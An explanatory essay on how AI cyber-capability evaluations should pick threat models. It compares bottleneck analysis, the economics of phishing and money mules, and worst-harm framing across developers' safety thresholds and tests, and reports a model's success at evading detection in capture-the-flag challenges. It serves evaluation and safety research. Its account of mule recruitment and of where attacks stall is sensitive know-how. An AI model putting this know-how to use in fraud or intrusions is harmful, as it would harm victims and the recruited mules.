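# Which Cyber Threats Should AI Evaluations Test?

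## What a cyber evaluation assumes about the attacker

A cyber evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or help a person do, to attack computer systems or the people who use them. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards, and they run evaluations to find out whether a new model has reached one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project that surveyed the policies of twelve developers, reports that nearly all of them include a threshold for cyberattacks. Evaluation results can decide whether a developer releases a model to the public. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos from general release over its implications for cybersecurity (Zhang, 2026).

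A developer can run only a few good tests, but the range of possible attacks is enormous. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) crossed short lists of attackers, targets and methods and got 560 combinations. Their organisation, SaferAI, went on to model nine. Anyone who builds a test has to choose what the model will attack and with what help. In doing so, they decide which threats the test should represent, often without stating that decision.

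### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies an attacker, target, method and harm, including the attacker's skill, resources and aims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises developers to write these assumptions down. Developers do this unevenly. In Zhang's survey, the start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars on computing. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" without specifying the skill level. Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Naver or Nvidia.

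The omission matters because the same test score can mean different things for different attackers. Suppose the same AI model is used by an amateur fraudster who poses as a supplier and emails a company a false invoice (business email compromise), and by a state team that steals documents from a defence ministry. The model may let the amateur carry out attacks that were previously too difficult. The state team could already do most of what it wanted, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 policy paper, expects such teams to gain mainly speed and perhaps new methods of attack.

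*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) roughly quantifies a similar contrast. It assumes that every attacker has an AI system that matches the best published results of the time, which were 55% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and 12.5% on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Under this assumption, expected annual losses from amateur phishing rise by a larger multiple than in any of the other eight scenarios, while expected losses from top-level state espionage fall.

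These estimates need careful handling because they came mostly from a language model playing five cybersecurity experts, and Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative. The fall for espionage is partly an artefact, since the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures, which lowered the average. Neither benchmark contains a phishing task, so the largest jump in the study is extrapolated from hacking puzzles to deceptive email. Across all nine scenarios, the help AI gave did not vary consistently with the attacker's skill, so the study is poor evidence that AI helps amateurs most. It illustrates fairly well how much has to be added from outside the test before a score can be used to estimate risk.

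The increase in an attacker's success, speed, scale or reach that comes from using AI is usually called uplift. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes capability uplift, where people can mount attacks that were beyond them, from throughput uplift, where they mount the same attacks faster or in greater numbers. For example, a fraudster who uses AI to send ten times as many emails of the same quality gains only throughput uplift.

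Marginal risk is the risk AI adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools against existing defences. Its size depends heavily on what counts as existing. In SaferAI's baseline, attackers get almost no benefit from AI. Amazon's threshold is based on what a model adds to other publicly available research or tools, which now include capable AI models that anyone can download. A new model could therefore look dangerous against SaferAI's baseline but unremarkable against Amazon's.

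### The attack chain, ATT&CK and the OC scale

Evaluators borrow much of their vocabulary from network defenders. One such term is the attack chain, the sequence of stages in an attack, from research on the target to the final harm. Rodriguez and colleagues use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

Suppose an intruder wants to steal a company's files. In reconnaissance, the intruder studies the company and its staff. In weaponization, they prepare a malicious file, and in delivery, they get it to an employee, perhaps as an email attachment. In exploitation, the file takes effect, either through a software flaw or because the employee opens it. In installation, the intruder gains a lasting foothold on the machine, and in command and control, they direct it from outside through a communication channel. In the last stage, actions on objectives, they steal the files.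 Some attacks need fewer stages. For example, a fraudster who sends a false invoice may never need a foothold on anyone's computer.

ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, is more detailed. It lists tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as gaining initial access to a network. Under each tactic it lists techniques, the specific methods, such as a phishing email with a malicious attachment. Murray and colleagues used fourteen tactics in their nine scenarios, but caution that a real attacker may skip some, repeat others or take them out of order. Because MITRE draws the entries from observed attacks, Zhang considers the catalogue less useful before a model's release, when the concern is people who have not yet attacked anyone.

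Neither scheme grades the attacker. To do that, many evaluators use a scale of operational capacity from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND designed the scale for a different purpose, protecting AI models' weights (the learned parameters that make a model work) from theft. The table gives the five levels, each with an example from the SaferAI scenarios.

| Level | Operations at this level | Example scenario |
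|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | Phishing and business email compromise |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | Data theft with purchased passwords |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of infrastructure |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

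An OC2 operation, for example, might be one proficient person with a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. The levels mark points on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those below it. Of the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND examined, its experts judged eight likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, also uses five levels of operational capacity.

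The scale rates operations rather than attackers, so one state can run both OC4 and OC5 operations, depending on how much it cares about the target. The scale also leaves out the attacker's aims. RAND places criminal hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists together at OC3, though they would choose very different targets with the same resources. A threat model therefore has to state the aim separately.

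### Kinds of test and the threats they stand for

The cheapest tests to run are sets of questions about attack methods. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, scored over 90% on one multiple-choice set, but notes that such tests have limits. A developer who relies on question sets assumes that the attacker lacks only knowledge and could carry out an attack once they knew how.

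In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model has to solve a self-contained hacking puzzle, and a program checks whether it found a hidden string. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 of these tasks to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now well out of date, and it solved 11. This setup assumes the attacker has already picked a target, knows there is a weakness to find and has connected the AI to hacking tools, so it tests only the technical problem of breaking in.

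A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack, for instance by moving between machines and gaining wider access rights. The corresponding threat is an attacker who hands most of an operation to AI. This attacker often has no need to hide either, because evaluators run these exercises without defenders in the network, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

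Uplift studies are trials that measure how much an AI system helps human users. Researchers typically assign participants at random, give one group an AI system and the other ordinary resources such as a search engine, and compare how well each group does. The participants stand in for the attacker, so a trial on students represents novices with as many hours as the researchers allow, and gives little idea of what a ransomware gang would gain. Zhang notes that results change with the choice of participants, the time limit and the tasks.

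In trials on human targets, researchers send participants AI-written messages and count how many click a link, open an attachment or give away information. These trials fit threats in which the attack depends on someone making a mistake and a better message makes that mistake more likely. They also assume that the attacker can manage everything else, including turning a click into money. Critics say that phishing received too much study because this step was never holding attackers back.

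Even the scoring rule assumes something about the attacker. Zhang asks whether evaluators should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. A hundred may be realistic for an attacker with money and time, but far less so for one whose first failed attempt would alert the target.

### Capability, adoption and harm

Most of these tests address one question: can the model do the task, or help someone do it? Whether an attacker would use the model for that purpose is a second question, and how much harm would follow is a third. People often run them together, as when a headline turns a high CTF score into a coming wave of attacks. A formula from Wisakanto and colleagues, which Murray and colleagues quote in their methodology paper, keeps them apart:

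P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". If a new model raised the first term from 0.5 to 1 (invented numbers), the probability of the harmful scenario would double, provided the other terms stayed the same. But if criminals already have a cheaper tool for the job and no reason to switch, the second term may be close to zero, and the probability would still be very small after doubling. The formula also leaves out the size of the harm, so it could give a false invoice and a regional blackout the same probability.

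Adoption is the hardest of the three to test before release because it depends on other people's costs, habits and fears. In the nine-scenario study, the simulated experts did not expect better AI to make each attacker strike much more often, partly because of the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure. RAND's feasibility scores combine whether a weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. A single combined score is convenient for planning defences, but it doesn't show whether skill was the obstacle, which is what people planning AI tests most need to know.

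Thresholds still concentrate on capability, although Murray and colleagues object that capability is only a source of risk and that a policy built on it never measures the risk itself. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds are more direct, but considers them hard to apply reliably because the estimates are so uncertain. Developers also choose a threat when they set capability thresholds. The Forum observes that most developers' thresholds concern help for low-skilled attackers and generally do not address highly skilled ones, who may be able to do the greatest harm.

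There are four main views on how to choose which threats to test. The first is to find a bottleneck, a stage that limits how many attacks people make or how well they succeed, and test whether AI eases it. The second is to start with the worst harm and work back to the abilities an attacker would need to cause it. The third is to test capability broadly, because its supporters doubt that anyone can pick the decisive ability in advance. The fourth is to estimate the loss from each threat with and without AI, and use those estimates to allocate testing effort. In practice, evaluators mix these approaches. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, advises developers to start with the most severe outcomes and then look for the bottlenecks on the way to them.

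## The view that tests should follow what limits attackers

In *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance* (2024), a short note on test design, Kamilė Lukošiūtė asked why criminals had not used language models to send far more phishing, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Her colleague Adam Swanda, a security expert, told her that models write such messages easily, but writing them isn't the bottleneck for attackers. She concluded that researchers should worry when models start to automate the tasks that are bottlenecks.

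If she is right, high scores on other stages matter much less. For example, a model that wrote flawless phishing emails would barely help a gang that already had more stolen passwords than it could use.

### Why ability alone does not predict use

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, built the idea into a three-part framework taken from standard risk assessment. The evaluator first names a hazard, a specific way to misuse a model, such as having it research victims. The evaluator then estimates how often attackers would misuse the model that way (frequency) and how much harm would follow (impact).

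A benchmark score covers only part of the frequency estimate, because attackers also have to want to use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons they might: the model may make an existing operation cheaper, which appeals to criminals who are after money; it may let them target many victims at once; it may be simple enough for people with little experience to use; and it may get past existing defences at least as well as the attacker's current method. Impact depends on who adopts the model and what they want, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who previously lacked the skill.

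Their worked example is phishing, where they judged that few attackers had adopted model-written email, even though it is cheap, easy to produce in bulk and available to anyone, and its fluent prose may help it get past spam filters. They suggest that the saving on writing may be too small compared with the other costs of a phishing operation, or that researchers may have tested the wrong skill. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in 2012 that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. If he is right, tests that score how convincing an email is measure a skill these scammers don't want.

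Lukošiūtė and Swanda also expected the impact to be small. People could already write phishing email, so the attack is not new. AI would bring in few newcomers, since anyone running a phishing operation still needs infrastructure and expertise.

They advise working through these questions before building a test, to avoid spending months measuring an ability that attackers have little use for. They applied the framework to chat assistants, which they rated a moderate risk even though the models agreed to most requests.

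The phishing example also shows a weakness in the framework. Model-written email meets most of the conditions for adoption, so someone using only the checklist would have predicted that attackers would adopt it widely. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reached the opposite conclusion because they looked at phishing statistics and saw no surge. Their main clue about what actually limits phishing was a sharp drop in recorded phishing after Freenom, a service that gave away domain names, shut down. The drop suggests that phishers depended on cheap web addresses, but it doesn't rule out that writing limited them too. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say it is unclear why there was no surge, and that attackers may simply be slow to adopt AI.

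Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reached a similar view by asking about marginal risk. They say a full analysis of a misuse should identify the threat, describe existing risk and defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions. They checked seven studies of models with freely available weights against this list and found six incomplete.

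One of the six, a 2023 study by Hazell, showed that models could help produce spear phishing messages, which attackers tailor to one recipient. Kapoor and colleagues found that the study did not cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. Email filters, for instance, can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct in what it measured. However, it can't show on its own that society faces more risk than before.

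### Google DeepMind's estimate of attack costs

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to use data to locate the bottlenecks. They began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group across 20 or more countries. From these and other incident records, they chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. Four are phishing, malware, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a website until it stops working) and zero-day attacks (which exploit a flaw unknown to those who could fix it). The other three are intercepting traffic between two parties and two ways of inserting malicious code through a website.

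The 12,000 attempts show where attackers asked AI for help, which may not be where they were stuck. An attacker might well ask a chatbot to do an easy but tedious job. To find the bottlenecks, the team also studied breach records from the security company Mandiant and surveyed ten of Google's experts in offensive security.

The survey covered thirteen attacks since 2010 that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. They included the Stuxnet sabotage, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry ransomware and the Equifax data breach. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. Seven attacks had two estimators. For the other six, a second expert commented on the first one's figures.

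Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and calculated each stage's share of the total cost. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
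| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all thirteen attacks, but individual attacks differ widely. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, the average for actions on objectives drops from 17.6% to 11.0%. Since SolarWinds is only one of thirteen attacks, this stage must have made up nearly all of its estimated cost. A developer worried about a repeat of SolarWinds would therefore test something quite different from what the averages suggest.

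The team then picked its 50 capture-the-flag challenges to match the bottlenecks. In some, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service. In others, it had to avoid detection or work its way through a simulated network. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 turns per challenge, with at most one command per turn. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones, or 11 in all. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers a breakthrough.

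The model did best on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, with a success rate of 40%, compared with 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) announced the study in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, where they said that existing tests often overlook evasion and persistence, meaning how attackers stay hidden and keep their access. Both are reasonable to test, but the survey offers only modest evidence that they are bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues place them mainly in installation and in command and control, the two cheapest stages, which together account for 9.6% of the average cost. The true figure for evasion is probably higher, because attackers do some of the work of hiding malware when they write it, during weaponization.

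None of the challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues describe required the model to deceive a person. This is odd, because the study includes phishing among its seven attack types and its records include attempts to write more persuasive fraud email. For the delivery stage, they list technical methods such as intercepting traffic. Their list of phishing bottlenecks may partly explain the omission, since it covers researching the target, creating the malicious file or link, and transmitting it, but not persuading the recipient. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they name sophisticated social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack) as a barrier that has limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. The study therefore doesn't measure how well Gemini could deceive the target of a phishing attack.

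### Costly stages and scarce ones

According to the survey figures, an attack would cost 8.3% less on average if AI made delivery free and changed nothing else. It would cost 35.9% less if AI made weaponization free instead. A model that removed just a quarter of the weaponization cost would save the attacker slightly more than free delivery would.

An attacker with a fixed budget could spend the savings on more attacks. At the average cost shares, if delivery were free, the same budget would cover about 9% more attacks (1 ÷ 0.917). If weaponization were free, it would cover about 56% more (1 ÷ 0.641). On these numbers, a developer with time for only one test should check whether a model can build malware and exploits rather than how well it delivers them.

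The 8.3% is not the cost of writing phishing email, though, because nobody in the survey estimated that cost separately. Rodriguez and colleagues discuss convincing phishing email under weaponization in one part of the paper and list persuasive fraud messages under delivery and exploitation in another. The estimates were also for rare, severe attacks by a highly paid specialist. A fraud gang that sends the same false invoice to thousands of firms would divide its money very differently.

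The calculation also assumes that an attacker who saves money at one stage can buy more of everything else, which is often untrue. Suppose a gang steals bank passwords by email and needs accomplices to launder the money. If every theft needs both a password and an accomplice, the scarcer of the two sets the limit:

accounts emptied = min(accounts stolen, accounts the launderers can handle)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. In an invented example, 100,000 emails a month give the gang access to 100 accounts, but its launderers can handle only 10, so it empties 10. If AI lets the gang send ten times as many emails, the gang gets into 1,000 accounts but still empties 10. Doubling the number of launderers would double the thefts without any AI.

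"Bottleneck" therefore has two meanings in this debate. Rodriguez and colleagues measure how much a stage costs. Lukošiūtė and Swanda are closer to asking what stops attackers from doing more, and even a cheap stage can stop them. Laundering might take up a small part of the gang's budget but still limit the whole operation if the gang can't find anyone else to do it.

Laundering is also missing from the Google survey, whose last stage is the attacker reaching their goal inside the victim's systems. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* criticises the survey for leaving out such "softer" skills, but calls it far more comprehensive and detailed than the institute's own work. The comparison is fair, since the institute's analysis is part of *AI and Cybersecurity*, an early, partial draft that relies on the judgement of an expert panel.

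### The shortage of money mules

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) makes the most detailed argument that laundering limits online theft, though it predates modern language models. It examines what happens after a thief gets someone's bank password. The thief can order a transfer, but the bank can reverse it when the customer complains. US rules limit a consumer's loss to $50 if they report the theft promptly, so banks have good reason to keep such transfers reversible.

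Thieves get around this by recruiting money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Many mules believe they have found a job working from home. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, give an example in which a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends on $8,100 through a service such as Western Union, in a transfer the bank can't reverse. When the fraud is discovered, the bank repays the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule, leaving the mule with a net loss of $8,100. A bank soon notices each mule, so the thief constantly needs new ones.

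Phishers' choice of targets supports this account. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, which handled $12 billion in transactions that year. Fidelity managed $1.3 trillion and protected its customers' accounts with just a username and password. Yet the four largest US financial firms, including Fidelity, together drew less than 1% of phishing attacks. Florêncio and Herley attribute the difference to how hard it is to get money out. PayPal exists to send money to strangers, whereas Fidelity mostly holds savings.

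Prices are also consistent with a shortage of mules. Sellers on criminal markets offered stolen bank logins for 5% of the account balance or less, which would leave at least 95% for whoever could empty the account. In 2010, the technology company Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every one the available mules could handle.

The price evidence is less convincing than the comparison of PayPal with Fidelity, which shows what attackers did rather than what they claimed. Florêncio and Herley point out that the published prices are asking prices, and that they knew of no study that had observed a completed sale. Sellers on these markets often cheat each other, which could lower prices even if mules were plentiful. Florêncio and Herley also quote the Cisco figure, an upper estimate, without testing it.

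Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small cut in the number of stolen accounts would not reduce fraud. By the same reasoning, a small rise would not increase it, which is the fixed-proportions result from the gang example. But a gang with more stolen accounts than it can use will pick the best ones, so extra accounts may let it steal somewhat more with the same mules.

Their conclusion covers only thefts from US consumers' bank accounts, and they say it may not apply elsewhere. jabenninghoff (2012), in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, reports the journalist Brian Krebs's objection that the main victims are small and mid-sized businesses, which are liable for their losses. Krebs is right that the mule does not always bear the loss. His objection is weaker against the claim that getting the money out is hard, because banks reversed transfers of much of the money in business cases he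 documented, including $1.8 million of the $2 million stolen from one title company.

Other crimes avoid the problem more easily. In business email compromise, an employee authorises the payment, so the argument about stolen passwords doesn't directly apply. A gang that extorts money can ask for payment in cryptocurrency, so the Golden Gate Institute for AI does not always count collecting the money as a bottleneck in extortion by denial of service. Concluding from the mule studies that laundering limits phishing would therefore be wrong for some of the most common uses of a deceptive email.

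The mule studies also suggest that AI could help thieves handle mules, which few people would think of as phishing. Thieves recruit mules with fake job offers and then have to keep them cooperative, which takes persuasive writing and conversation. A model that did this well could ease the mule shortage that makes phishing email unimportant. A test of whether a model can talk job seekers into forwarding money would resemble existing tests of deceptive messages, but would measure something closer to what limits thieves. Banks would still close the mules' accounts, so more recruits would not remove the limit entirely.

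### When the limit moves

Once AI eases one bottleneck, another stage becomes the limit. Suppose a model helped the invented gang recruit enough mules for its launderers to handle 200 accounts a month. The gang would then empty all 100 accounts it gets into, and the number of stolen accounts would limit its thefts. Sending more phishing email would now lead to more theft, so the developer should run the phishing test, which it had been right to skip before.

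The Google survey shows the same effect. Delivery averages 8.3% of the total cost, below the 10% mark that defines a bottleneck. If AI eliminated the cost of weaponization, delivery would rise to about 13% of the remaining cost (8.3 ÷ 64.1) and become a bottleneck without becoming any harder. To account for such changes, Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their set of attacks, like the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation.

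An analysis can therefore be sound when it is made and still mislead developers later. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from using open models to find software vulnerabilities as low, because attackers already had automated tools for the job and there was no known case of anyone successfully using an open model for it. One of their stated assumptions was that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic's later decision to withhold Mythos shows how quickly such an assumption can need rechecking, though it doesn't refute their rating, because Mythos is not an open model. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

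The Golden Gate Institute holds that several steps can limit an attacker at once. It calls a step rate-limiting if it gets much harder the more an attacker does it. In *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, it gives the example of a spear phisher who can write faster with AI but soon runs out of employees whose public profiles offer useful details, so each new target takes more searching. The institute expects a large rise in attacks only if AI helps with every rate-limiting step, doesn't help defenders as much, and doesn't set off a reaction such as arrests or better filters.

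These conditions are strict and probably too simple. If a step gets gradually harder, attackers who save effort elsewhere can still do slightly more of it. The institute also notes that improving the quality of attacks may do more damage than increasing their number, since a rise in volume alerts defenders. A model that doubled each email's success rate without increasing the number of emails could get past a limit that a bulk mailer would hit.

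The limits also depend on the attacker. One member of the institute's panel said that countries that attack infrastructure or spy on others already have the technical skill and are held back mainly by the need for intelligence about their targets. The Google survey can't confirm or refute this, because it measured what the work would cost a Google specialist. A stage of an attack may be expensive to repeat even when something else keeps a state from attacking more often.

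The experts disagree even about phishing. The Golden Gate Institute for AI lists email crafting and social engineering among the bottlenecks for phishing tailored to individuals, and says that setting up infrastructure is not one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda hold nearly the opposite view of phishing in general. They and the institute disagree partly because they count different things as writing. In *AI Capability Levels*, the institute describes crafting a targeted email as searching for the person online, following up leads and choosing the most useful details. Most of that is reconnaissance in the attack chain, and reconnaissance had the second-largest share of costs in the Google survey. Swanda could be right that models can write the prose easily, and research could still limit how many good messages a spear phisher can send.

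Neither side has measurements from working phishing operations. Lukošiūtė concedes that modelling attackers accurately is hard, and her note rests on a colleague's experience and a few statistics. The institute's view comes from expert judgement in a draft. The disagreement affects what a developer would test. A developer who followed Swanda would not test phishing email, while one who followed the institute would test whether a model can research hundreds of employees and write to each of them convincingly.

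Making one stage of an attack cheaper can also lead to attacks that weren't worth attempting before. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues this about organisations that spend very little on security. They have assumed that attackers had too little to gain from targeting them, but AI may make that assumption false by changing the economics of each additional attack.

The size of the saving can then be misleading. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs $1,050 and brings in $1,000 on average (invented numbers again), so criminals would expect to lose money on it. If delivery accounts for 8.3% of the cost and AI makes it free, the cost falls to about $963 and the attack becomes profitable. The same saving on an attack that costs $2,000 and brings in $1,000 would still leave it unprofitable. The number of new attacks depends on how many potential victims were only slightly unprofitable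 to attack, and a survey of thirteen famous attacks has no data on that.

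## The view that tests should follow the worst harm

Developers wrote their safety frameworks mainly to prevent severe harm. Supporters of this view conclude that a test should show whether a model would enable someone to cause such harm. A model that doubles the number of false invoices makes more work for banks and police, but if a model lets a small group shut down a power grid, people could die before anyone finds out how the attackers got in.

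OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this reasoning. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

OpenAI tracks an area of ability most closely if the risk from it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the abilities that lead to it. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people suffer it at once or have no feasible way to put it right. Cybersecurity is one of three areas that OpenAI tracks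 this way.

This approach's main advantage over studying bottlenecks is that it can cover attacks nobody has made yet. OpenAI accepts that experience is a good source of evidence on existing risks, but argues that developers may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. Researchers studying today's phishing gangs could identify every bottleneck correctly and still miss an attack that no gang has been able to attempt.

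### From a feared outcome to a test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers can decide what to test by working back from a disaster. They first list extreme outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, by consulting experts and studying past cases. The Forum's examples are NotPetya and the Morris worm, two self-spreading programs that did damage far beyond the first machines they infected. For each outcome, developers write a scenario that states the attacker, the flaw, the techniques, the stages and the likely impact. They then identify the stages where AI would be necessary or a large advantage, and test for the abilities those stages require.

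If the feared outcome is a blackout, the attackers would have to enter the power company's office network, move from there to the machines that control the equipment, and know which commands would cause damage. If they usually fail at the last step, a developer should test whether a model understands grid equipment. This approach applies the bottleneck method only to attacks that could end in disaster. It leaves out fraud schemes, even though one might have an obvious bottleneck that AI could remove.

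The Forum gives no numerical threshold for "extreme". It says a clear line is hard to draw because flaws and patches keep changing, and because finding a flaw helps someone trying to fix it as much as someone trying to exploit it.

### How a threshold's wording selects the tests

OpenAI divides its cyber threshold into two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

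The table compares these levels with the thresholds of five other developers. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. The company still used it for decisions in September 2026, although Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising it. The Forum published the other wordings in February 2026, and the companies may have changed them since.

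| Threshold | Attacker | Target | Required ability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Reasonably hardened targets, or systems with useful flaws | Remove bottlenecks to scaling, for example by automating whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | A much larger volume of existing attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | "Unilateral actors" | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets generally | Build working zero-day exploits without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Catastrophe, for example through military or industrial systems |
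| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Give sufficient help with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Not stated | Not stated | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, for example with new exploits, complex malware or hard-to-detect intrusions | Destruction, with no amount given |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not stated | A well-protected corporate network | Break in from start to finish automatically | Compromise of the network |
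| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not stated | Popular software that follows best security practice | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders patch them | Not stated |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not stated | Individuals and companies | Run long-form fraud and scams at scale | Widespread economic damage |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled person | Systems with high-value flaws | Find new flaws and automate their exploitation | Not stated |
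| Microsoft, High | Low-to-medium skilled person | Includes critical infrastructure | Give meaningful help in creating and carrying out attacks | Severe disruption or destruction |

Short phrases in these thresholds determine what evaluators have to build. Anthropic mentions intrusions that are hard to detect, so its evaluators need a monitored network. Meta's Cyber 1 gives the example of a fully updated network that requires a second login check besides the password, so a model that relies on old flaws or a single stolen password should fail. For Cyber 2, the model has to exploit a flaw before defenders fix it, so the result depends partly on speed.

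Google DeepMind's threshold is much less specific, so evaluators have to decide which attackers to consider and how much help is "sufficient". The cost survey by Rodriguez and colleagues provides some guidance, since it started from attacks that had caused or could have caused severe harm. But another team could read the same threshold and run a trial with novices instead.

OpenAI's High level is taken directly from the bottleneck view. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the two kinds of automation in the table are only examples. On a literal reading, a model that could recruit and manage thousands of money mules might qualify. But OpenAI's tests for the High level follow the two examples, which both involve breaking into computers.

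### How far developers agree

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack without human help. The Forum also says that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign.

The companies' wording is stronger evidence that they agree on automation than that they agree on novices. Of the six, only Amazon and Microsoft say how skilled the attacker is. Amazon describes an attacker with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive security. Microsoft's Critical level includes help for experts with ample resources, which makes it an exception to the Forum's remark that thresholds generally leave out highly skilled attackers.

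Two companies could also adopt the same wording, test the same model and reach opposite decisions. The Forum points out that companies look for "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without a common measure of it, and that they have no shared standard for a well-protected target.

The Forum advises developers to combine evidence from several tests, and says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. It lists five abilities as strong indicators if a model significantly outperforms existing resources at them: planning attacks, finding new zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target alone. Planning includes collecting information about targets, which would help a spear phisher. Persuading a person is not on the list, though the Forum mentions social engineering elsewhere as a skill that evaluators test. A developer who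 followed this advice could find that a model was excellent at deceiving people and still have little reason to change its decision about the threshold.

### The High decision on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had been expecting a High model for some months. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that the scores of OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

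OpenAI applied High safeguards for the first time in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company chose its tests. OpenAI analysed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid discovery. It then matched a test to each skill.

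OpenAI tested whether models could find exploits with professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts. It tested whole attacks on a cyber range. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, and scored single attempts. Single attempts suit a test of consistency because repeated failures can give an attacker away.

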